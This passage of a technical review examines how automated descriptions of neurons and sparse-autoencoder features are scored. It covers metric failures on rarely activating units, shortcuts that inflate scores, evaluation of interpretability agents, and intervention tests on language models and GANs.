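Most of the failing metrics work reasonably well for neurons that activate on at least a tenth of inputs, but they fail when activations are rarer. Suppose a neuron activates on 200 of 100,000 inputs. The correct description fits exactly those 200. A description that is too narrow fits only 100 of them, while one that is too broad fits all 200 plus 200 others.

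| Metric | Narrow description | Correct description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

The neuron is inactive on half of the inputs that the broad description fits, but the description's accuracy is 0.998 because the other 99,600 inputs neither fit it nor activate the neuron. IoU ignores those inputs, so it is only 0.50, however rare the activations are. Mean activation difference barely changes for the narrow description because the 100 active inputs it misses are a small part of an average over 99,900.

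Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers now describe more than any other unit, often activate even more rarely, so a metric that works only for common activations is a poor choice for them.

Rare activation also explains why correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues used top-and-random sampling. In this method, half of the test inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly, and half are random. OpenAI's simulation scores use the same mix. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind. In the example above, the correct and broad descriptions both fit all 25 top inputs and differ only on the 200 extra inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of those 200 is about 5%, so both descriptions get the same score about 95% of the time.

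OpenAI's excerpts do contain inactive words, so a broad description can still make some wrong predictions. But Oikarinen and colleagues think the sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1 scores for descriptions with very high simulation scores. Tests that compare activating excerpts with random ones, as detection scoring often does, should have a similar weakness. Near misses, like the contrasting texts that FeatureExplainer writes, are more likely than random text to reveal that a description is too broad.

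### Neurons with known functions

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric could distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones. They used units with known functions, such as final-layer neurons that each represent a class, and scored every description in a list against every neuron. They measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and close to 0 for random guessing.

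Across ten combinations of model, dataset and label source, correlation had the highest average score (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling averaged 0.66.

Recall can fail much worse than the averages suggest. It scored 0.999 on an image classifier with 1,000 separate classes, because none of the wrong class names was a broader version of the right one. When Oikarinen and colleagues added neurons and descriptions for broader categories, recall fell to 0.08 while correlation stayed at 0.94. Hidden neurons have no fixed list of classes, so a describer can always choose a broader term.

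Those figures are based on human labels. When an image-text model labelled which images fitted each description instead, correlation's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and AUPRC scored highest, at 0.75. So mistakes in *c*ₜ can matter more than the choice among the good metrics. The test also relies mainly on final-layer neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may behave differently.

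They recommend against using cosine similarity despite its high score, because it depends on a neuron's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores did not change. Adding a constant to a hidden neuron's activation makes no functional difference, since the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the average first.

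Better metrics need more labels. Recall requires labels only for the active inputs, whereas correlation requires them for inputs across the whole range of activity, and most of those labels will be 0. Researchers can reduce the number of labels needed by sampling informative inputs more often and then weighting them to correct for this, so that an input ten times as likely to be sampled as another counts a tenth as much. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that this technique, called importance sampling, cut labelling costs about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling. Top-and-random sampling also favours the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, but it doesn't correct for doing so.

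### Why generated inputs favour narrow descriptions

Many recent methods test a description by generating images or text from it and recording the neuron's response. Suppose a neuron responds to all cats, but the description is "black cats". The generator produces ten pictures of black cats, and all of them activate the neuron, while control images from an ordinary dataset rarely do. "Black cats" therefore gets an excellent score, and "cats" may score no higher. If the neuron responds slightly more to black cats than to other cats, the narrower description will score higher.

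Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to missing labels. The evaluation labels each image from the prompt 1 and everything else 0, including any controls that happen to show a black cat. Half or more of the correct labels could be missing. Researchers therefore tend to use metrics that missing labels hardly affect, such as inverse AUC or mean activation difference. This is sensible, but the same metrics also hardly change when the description is too narrow. The scores for SASC and MAIA are of this type.

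A high score on generated inputs is still evidence that inputs matching the description activate the neuron. Scoring this way can also expose descriptions that are wrong or far too broad. But it reveals little about what else activates the neuron, so it is more useful to an auditor looking for a known concept than to an editor who plans to remove the neuron.

A description that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron can still do well on either Ji and colleagues' activation rate or PRISM's best-of-five score.

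One solution, used by Huang and colleagues, is to combine precision on generated inputs with recall on existing ones into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that other metrics that fail on their own can also work in pairs if their weaknesses differ. AUC combined with inverse AUC passed both tests on simulated neurons, but recall combined with AUC did not, because recall and AUC both favour broad descriptions. A separate model can also label all the images, including the controls, so that *c*ₜ no longer depends on the prompts.

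MILAN's tests compared each description with a "correct" one written by people. That avoids these problems, but Oikarinen and colleagues object that it assumes each neuron has one correct description, which is doubtful for polysemantic neurons and for visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

### Scores that do not depend on the description

Even a sound metric can give a misleading result if the test inputs contain clues to the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found one in OpenAI's public evaluation files, which list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions.

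The rule works because a correlation across several excerpts measures two different skills: identifying the excerpts in which the neuron is active, and identifying the words within them. Top-and-random sampling creates large differences between excerpts, so the rule can score well without getting any individual word right. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which probably inflates its score somewhat.

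In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, where a model judges marked words, the position of the mark was another clue to the answer. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the middle token had the strongest activation in 91% of the activating excerpts, because the software had cropped the excerpts around that token. Chen's rule was to answer yes whenever the middle token was marked. It achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

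Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, a much smaller lead. There is also little sign that the language models used the clue, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The result mainly shows that a high fuzzing score is not enough to establish that a description is informative.

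A simple control, which PRISM also used, is to repeat the test with other units' descriptions. On ordinary passages cropped at random positions, an open simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The right descriptions clearly helped, even though 0.194 is lower than many published scores. Chen recommends reporting the score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the description.

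Scores for individual features also vary between runs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four kinds of scoring on sparse autoencoder features from two language models, changing the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

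Changing only the random draw reshuffled the rankings. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection scores had the same problem, although they were the most stable overall. Rewording a description had little effect on simulation or detection scores but changed fuzzing scores considerably.

Averaging over all features hid this instability. On the smaller model, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. So a published average may be fairly reliable even if the scores of individual features are not. This is a problem for auditors and editors, who often use scores to decide which few features to trust. Scoring each feature on several draws and averaging the scores should make that choice less arbitrary.

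### Evaluating agents against published findings

An agent's explanation of a whole mechanism is harder to score. A common approach is to check whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this on six published circuit analyses and found several reasons for caution.

Their agent studied attention heads and whole feed-forward layers rather than single neurons, and it had more than black-box access to the model. It could see which earlier words a head attended to, translate a component's output into vocabulary words, and replace a component's output with the same component's output on another text. But checking an agent's descriptions of neurons against human answers could run into the same problems.

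The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, used about 14 tool calls per component to examine results, propose several hypotheses and design more experiments. It then grouped components with similar roles. For comparison, the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one pass. GPT-5 matched each answer to one of the roles in the published analysis.

Both systems often agreed with the published roles, but neither did so consistently. Overall, the agent did no better than the single pass. Haklay and colleagues note that scoring only the final answer gives the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts. That criticism is fair, but if the extra experiments had made its answers more accurate, the agent should have scored somewhat higher.

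The human answers were not always reliable either. One published analysis called a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of varied text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. This doesn't directly refute the original label, which described the head's role in one task. But a grader using that label would have marked the agent wrong for leaving out a pattern that often doesn't appear.

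The agent may also have memorised some answers during training. One of the six tasks was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without any experimental results, it listed many of the correct heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the analysis. For another task, Claude answered that it did not recognise the circuit but still guessed a mechanism similar to the published one.

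The researchers mixed the experimental results for the GPT-2 circuit with randomly shuffled ones to see how much the systems relied on memory. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. Accuracy may have held steady before that point because the systems filled gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

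Neuron description could have the same problem, since descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL have been public since 2023. Scoring against activations gives some protection, because even a memorised description scores well only if it predicts the neuron's activity.

For circuits, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, those that determine what information it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-word predictions and used the average as the distance between the two heads.

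They then calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. On five of the tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, again similar to those of the single pass. On four of these tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the fifth there was almost no relationship.

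Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It applies only to attention heads, and the scores varied widely between runs. It also evaluates the groups rather than their descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads and still be wrong about what they do. An agent that had memorised a good published grouping would also score well.

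## Why a description of inputs may not tell what the neuron does

The scores in the previous section compare a description with a neuron's activations. A high score supports the claim "this neuron fires on text about money". Someone who wants to change how a model handles money needs to know whether the model uses this neuron to handle such text. A neuron encodes information if its activation reveals that information, and the model uses the information if changing the activation would change the output in the relevant way.

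Oikarinen and colleagues treat the two claims as different problems that may need different methods. Most researchers test only the first. The 2025 survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists ten studies that scored descriptions by simulation and three that tested them by intervening on the model.

### A neuron the output does not depend on

Suppose a tiny spam filter has two neurons, A and B. Both return 1 if a message mentions money and 0 if it doesn't, so "mentions money" describes each of them perfectly. The filter flags a message if its score reaches 1. Here are two ways it might compute the score:

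- Filter 1: score = 0 × A + 1 × B
- Filter 2: score = min(1, A + B)

The table shows what happens to a message that mentions money.

| Change to the neurons | Score in filter 1 | Score in filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In filter 1, A has a weight of zero, so it can never affect the score. In filter 2, both neurons affect the score, but they carry the same information, so removing either one makes no difference. An editor who switched off A to stop the filter from flagging messages about money would fail in both cases.

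Switching a neuron off can also miss an effect that switching it on would reveal. Filter 2 still works with A switched off, but if a message doesn't mention money, setting A to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1 and the filter flags the message.

Real models show similar behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT. They ranked the 768 neurons in a layer by relevance to a property, then altered the highest-ranked ones. In most settings, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the model's error rate.

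Shifting each activation from its average for one kind of word towards, and often past, its average for another worked better than setting it to zero. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 from one Spanish gender to the other made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time. Setting the same neurons to zero never had this effect and caused errors on only 1% of words. The model may therefore still be using a neuron even if setting it to zero changes nothing.

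The neurons that best revealed a property were not always the best ones to alter. One ranking method was especially good at picking small sets of revealing neurons. But when it was used to change English tense in layer 2, it took 150 neurons to get the right verb in the wrong tense 26% of the time. A simpler method, which was usually worse at picking revealing neurons, reached 38% with 30 neurons.

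### Testing GPT-4's descriptions both ways

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports tests of both claims on the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (OpenAI had put the number of such descriptions at just over 1,000.)

Their observational test treats a description as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". The neuron should have an activation above zero on every string in the set and on no others. To look for strings that fit the description but left the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To look for strings that activated the neuron but didn't fit, they searched a large body of text for activating strings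 and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit.

On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated its neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fit the description. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but they were supposed to be the best of more than 300,000. The 50% figure may understate their accuracy a little, since the test counts even very weak activations and GPT-4 had worked from the strongest ones. That doesn't explain the 64% figure, because the other 36% of fitting strings didn't activate the neuron at all.

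One neuron was described as responding to "days of the week", but it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it responded to days only when they followed "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to large ones.

Some descriptions were too ambiguous to test precisely. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which makes it unclear what they cover. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for describing neurons.

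They also trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept from several neurons at once. The F1 score was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions matched the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. Many neurons evidently carried some information about each concept, much as both neurons do in filter 2.

The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron in the way its description suggests. It runs the model on a source prompt *s* and records the neuron's activation, *a*(*s*). It then runs the model on a base prompt *b*, replacing the neuron's activation with *a*(*s*). The neuron passes if

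output(*b*, with *a* set to *a*(*s*)) = output(*s*).

Suppose the base prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the swap should make the model answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that cover about 80,000 of the descriptions, including numbers, verbs and locations. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. They swapped neurons in groups, starting with the 1% whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores and working up to every neuron in the tested layers. They compared these groups with random neurons, and with neurons that were active on the concept's words and inactive on the other words in the test prompts.

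Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. The one exception was neurons described as responding to numbers, and even they had far less effect than neurons chosen by their activations. Swapping all the neurons did change the answers, so the information passed through them, but the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough. They conclude that using these descriptions to choose which neurons to edit works about as well as choosing at random.

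Input-based evidence can still be useful for editing. The most effective selection method also used only inputs and activations, though it had the advantage of using the test prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons it ranked highest accounted for 80% of the effect. If the only problem were the gap between what a neuron encodes and how the model uses it, this method should have failed too, so inaccurate descriptions were probably a large part of the problem.

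A neuron can also fail the swap test and still be useful to the model. If a neuron has the same activation for every year, swapping its value between two years changes nothing, but the model could still use it to recognise that a word is a year. A neuron that fails may also matter for a task that nobody tried.

### The same neuron on different texts

A description can be accurate for one collection of text and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of text through the same BERT model. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most strongly activated it began with dates and described past events. The sentences from novels that did so described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

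Someone who used only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt the pattern they saw. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

BERT represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and a "neuron" in this study is one position in the list. Sentences with similar meanings have similar lists, so if one question about a song has a high value at position 221, other questions about songs probably will too, even if position 221 does not track songs in general. The four collections also differ so much that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its list. Each collection therefore supplies its own cluster of similar sentences at the top of the ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that their annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there, and Oikarinen and colleagues partly blame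 looking only at the strongest activations.

To look for more general meanings, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons have meanings that carry over between collections.

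Suppose an auditor describes a model's neurons using Quora questions, but the model will read historical documents. The description "meaning of songs" would make neuron 221 seem irrelevant, even though dated events may activate it.

Combining the collections before choosing exemplars only partly solves the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations did not overlap. In those cases, the top ten from the combined text would all come from one collection, and the describer would not see the pattern in the other. It is safer to test the description separately on each kind of text, including the kind the model will process in use.

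*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses the risk of this illusion. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It takes exemplars from The Pile, which combines text from many sources, and each neuron's exemplars came from at least two of them. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

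### Describing what a unit promotes

Another approach is to describe a unit by its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

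They propose two methods. VocabProj uses the unit's vector *v*, the direction in which the unit pushes the model's internal representation. It calculates

*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*),

where LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step and *W* is the model's matrix for scoring words, which Avrahamy and colleagues also use. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

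TokenChange measures the unit's effect by holding its activation at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, then averaging the change in each word's output score. The words are ranked by this change, and the description is based on the 20 at each end. Both methods take much less computation than searching a large body of text for exemplars.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from three language models and neurons from a fourth. In the input test, a description passes if sentences written to fit it activate the feature or neuron more, on average, than neutral sentences do. In the output test, the model writes text while the researchers hold the feature or neuron's activation high. A language model then uses the description to pick out this text from among three sets, the other two of which were produced with random features or neurons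 held high. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on exemplars did better on the input test, while those from the two new output-based methods did better on the output test, with some differences as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining exemplars with both output-based methods usually beat any single method on both tests, by 6% to 10% for features of Gemma-2. The exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where descriptions that Choi and colleagues had chosen from many attempts by simulation score did slightly better than the combination.

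Even so, the best results on the output test were only about 66% for features of the representation that passes between layers, and 45% to 50% for units in the feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy. Holding a unit at a very high value may also produce effects the unit rarely has in ordinary use. Both output methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a unit that tracks something like a word's position in the text.

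They also compared the exemplar-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features and covered complementary aspects for 23%. The VocabProj description was more general for another 23%, and the two had no clear connection for the remaining 13%. Choosing units by their input scores may even lead to the wrong choices for steering, which means changing a model's output by setting a unit's activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions.

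Output descriptions can also help when the probing dataset lacks inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that seemed dead because they had never activated on the standard dataset, and wrote prompts using the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the representation between layers, but only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single word, so these features may still be inactive on ordinary text.

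### Separate descriptions of causes and effects

*ADAG*, published in April 2026, describes groups of neurons with similar roles in a task, and gives each group one description of what drives it and another of what it promotes. Both start from gradients. For a neuron with activation *m*, an input token represented by *x*ᵢ, and an output word with score *y*ⱼ,

input attribution = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

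output contribution = *m* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*.

Attribution can estimate how much of a neuron's activation comes from each token and how much the neuron adds to each possible next word. Exemplars usually mark the token where a neuron activated, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. An exemplar-based description of a neuron in a later layer may therefore focus on the wrong words.

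The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups of neurons that people had already identified in a study of how Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A language model's descriptions of what drives each group had an average simulation score of 0.774, about the same as an expert's 0.779. Its descriptions of what the groups promote scored 0.812, compared with 0.648 for the expert's. The language model's scores come from the best of 20 attempts at each description.

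They then let the system form its own groups and set them to zero one at a time. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. These effects fit the labels, which is better evidence for someone editing the model than a description score. But most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers when removed.

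A neuron's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In filter 2, A and B add up to 2 when a message mentions money, and the cap reduces this to 1. An ordinary gradient would give both neurons a contribution of zero, because a small change to either one leaves the score at the cap. *ADAG* treats the cap as multiplication by a fixed number, here ½, so each neuron would get a contribution of 0.5. That is a reasonable way to share the credit, but removing A would still leave the score at 1. The descriptions also come from the prompts for one task, so the groups may have other roles in other tasks.

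### Which methods are still black-box

VocabProj uses weights and *ADAG* uses gradients, so neither is a black-box method. TokenChange is a borderline case. It needs no weights or gradients, and in effect it treats the rest of the model as a second black box that takes the unit's activation as input and outputs the list of word scores. But, like the swaps used by Huang and colleagues, it requires control over activations, which an outside auditor may not have.

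### What auditors and editors need to know

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical model registers a patient's race. The auditor needs accurate descriptions of inputs that show which neurons respond to race on records like the ones the model will process. A neuron that responds to race is relevant even if removing it doesn't change the model's outputs, because other neurons may carry the same information. But to claim that race affects the model's decisions, the auditor also needs evidence about outputs.

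An editor needs to know how changing a neuron affects the model's output, including on inputs that the neuron's description leaves out. Removing A from filter 1 has no effect, but no one could discover this just by feeding in messages and reading A's activation. Descriptions of inputs can still give the editor a shortlist of neurons to test. The editor then has to change those neurons, both singly and in groups, and check what happens to the output.

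## How larger procedures use neuron descriptions

A procedure that uses neuron descriptions to audit or edit a model typically has four steps:

1. Describe every unit in the part of the model under study.
2. Filter the descriptions, by searching them for certain words or by having a person or language model judge each one.
3. Check the units that pass the filter, for example by looking at their exemplars or running experiments on them.
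4. Inspect the remaining units, remove them, or combine them in a new classifier.

Hernandez and colleagues follow this template when they search for face detectors and when they remove text neurons. Some researchers instead choose units by their effect on the model and read the descriptions afterwards, while others start from a list of concepts and build units to match.

### How errors carry through the steps

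Suppose a model has 1,000 units, and 50 of them respond to image backgrounds that the model should ignore. Suppose also that a search of the descriptions finds 80% of those 50 units and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted units | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other units | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| All units | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

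The search classifies 94% of the units correctly, yet only 46% of the units it flags are unwanted. Other units outnumber unwanted ones 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags. If only 10 of the 1,000 units were unwanted, the same error rates would give 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones.

Checking the flagged units with an experiment reduces false alarms. Suppose the experiment accepts 90% of the unwanted units and 10% of the others. The final list then contains 36 unwanted units and about 5 others, so 88% of it is right. The experiment also rejects 4 unwanted units, which raises the number missed from 10 to 14.

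Checking the flagged units cannot find the 10 that the search missed, and a random sample of 100 of the 912 unflagged units would have about a 31% chance of including none of those 10.

The harm these errors do depends on how the flagged units are used. An auditor who inspects all 88 wastes time on the 48 false alarms, while an editor who removes all 88 without checking them may damage the model. The 10 missed units can also have a disproportionate effect. If the 50 unwanted units contribute equally and their effects add up, removing 40 of them eliminates 80% of the effect. But if any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour, as in the spam filter where two neurons carried the same information, removing 40 leaves the behaviour unchanged.

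Real errors are also less random than these. For example, a describer that treats English as the default may miss every English-specific feature.

### Switching units on and off in an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator that turns random numbers into realistic images. The generator's units activate before the image exists, so a unit whose activity matches the trees in the image may help produce them but isn't detecting them.

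Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, first labelled the units with a form of Network Dissection in which another model outlined the objects in generated images. They then forced groups of units on or off and measured how the images changed. For a class of object *c*, the average causal effect of a group of units is

δ = E[*s*_c(*x*_on)] − E[*s*_c(*x*_off)],

where *s*_c is 1 at locations where the object appears and 0 elsewhere. If trees appear at 12% of locations with the units on and 3% with them off, the effect is 0.09. Bau and colleagues also divided by how common each class is, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

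Objects usually depend on several units, and a layer of 512 units has too many combinations to try. The researchers therefore let each unit's intervention strength vary between 0 and 1 and used gradients to find the strengths with the largest effect, with a penalty that favoured small interventions. They chose which units to change from these measured effects, after using labels to decide which objects to study.

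In a GAN that generates conference rooms, Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows by switching off a different set of 20 units for each. When they tried the same with tables and chairs, the objects only became smaller or sparser. They suspect that the generator treats chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

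Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, chose units by their labels, which follows the template more closely. In one layer of a GAN that generates images of churches, they ranked the units by how well each matched trees, then removed the top 20. Over 10,000 images, this reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. The generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

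This is good evidence that the labels tracked what the units do. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also have been able to produce trees. Similarly, the researchers found that a GAN that generates kitchens often produced large windows even when a unit labelled as a window unit was inactive.

A unit's effect can also depend on where in the image it is switched on, which a reader would not expect from the label alone. Switching on 20 door units at a suitable place on a building usually added a door in a fitting size and style, but switching them on in the sky or on a tree almost never did.

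### How many units the labels miss

*GAN Dissection* also reports real figures to compare with the invented ones. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the highlighted regions in the top images for each of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, so people could clearly interpret these units. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. About a quarter of the interpretable units therefore had no acceptable label, so a search would probably miss them.

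One unit consistently produced white bars at the top and bottom of the image, but the method could not label it because the segmentation model had no category for such shapes. People labeled another unit "sofa", while the method labeled it "ceiling". The human label isn't necessarily better, because the people had seen only the top 20 images, while the method had counted many ceiling activations across a sample of 1,000.

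Bau and colleagues also looked for units that cause visible flaws in generated images. In about ten minutes, someone viewed the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in a layer and flagged 20 units. Removing these lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones as a group, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units instead left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time. The researchers measured the distance on images that strongly activate the flagged units, so the average image probably improved less.

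This procedure follows the template, but uses a human judge instead of written descriptions. The researchers also tried replacing the judge with an automatic score based on how unrealistic each unit's top images were. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were on the human list, so an automatic filter can miss half of what a person would flag, even when it is designed to detect the same problem.

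### Measuring the damage before reading the labels

Bau and colleagues reversed the order for an image classifier, measuring the units' effects before reading their labels. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, one at a time. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images.

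For "ski resort", the four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy on new images. Ski-resort accuracy measures how well the model tells ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Overall accuracy measures how well it chooses among all 365 kinds of scene, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Overall accuracy |
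|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

Unlike removing the tree units, this experiment does not test the descriptions, because the accuracy figures would be the same even if the label "snow" were wrong. Only the explanation of why those units matter would change. It would also be risky to search for units labelled "snow" and expect all of them to matter for ski resorts. The researchers found, though, that units important to many scenes tended to match their labels better, so a good match is some evidence of importance.

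*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing units selective for one class did not seem to harm overall accuracy more than removing other units. This doesn't show that selective units are unimportant, because an average over hundreds of classes can hide the loss of one. Removing 20 units made the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Anyone who edits a network by removing units should therefore measure accuracy on the classes those units might affect.

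### Comparing groups of neurons by the wording of their descriptions

Researchers can also use descriptions to test which kinds of neurons a model relies on. Hernandez and colleagues described the neurons of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with MILAN, which favours phrases that fit a neuron's exemplars better than they fit neurons in general. They scored each description on its length, the complexity of its grammar, its numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions, and the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words. For each property, they removed neurons 2% at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the classifier's accuracy after each step. They compared the results with those from removing neurons in five random orders.

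Removing neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than removing neurons in random orders. Neurons with such descriptions tend to respond to attributes, such as colours, or to spatial relations, such as the area on top of a line. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

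The wording of a description is therefore related to the neuron's importance, but the neuron's layer may explain the difference. Neurons described with adjectives were most common in the early layers, and those whose descriptions contained dissimilar words were more common in the late layers. Damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so early neurons might matter more whatever they respond to. Comparing each group with random neurons from the same layers would help to show whether the difference comes from the layer or from what the neurons respond to.

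Some neurons may also have ended up in the adjective group because MILAN tends to use more adjectives than people do. In tests on other networks, adjectives made up 19.8% of the words in its descriptions, compared with 9.4% in people's.

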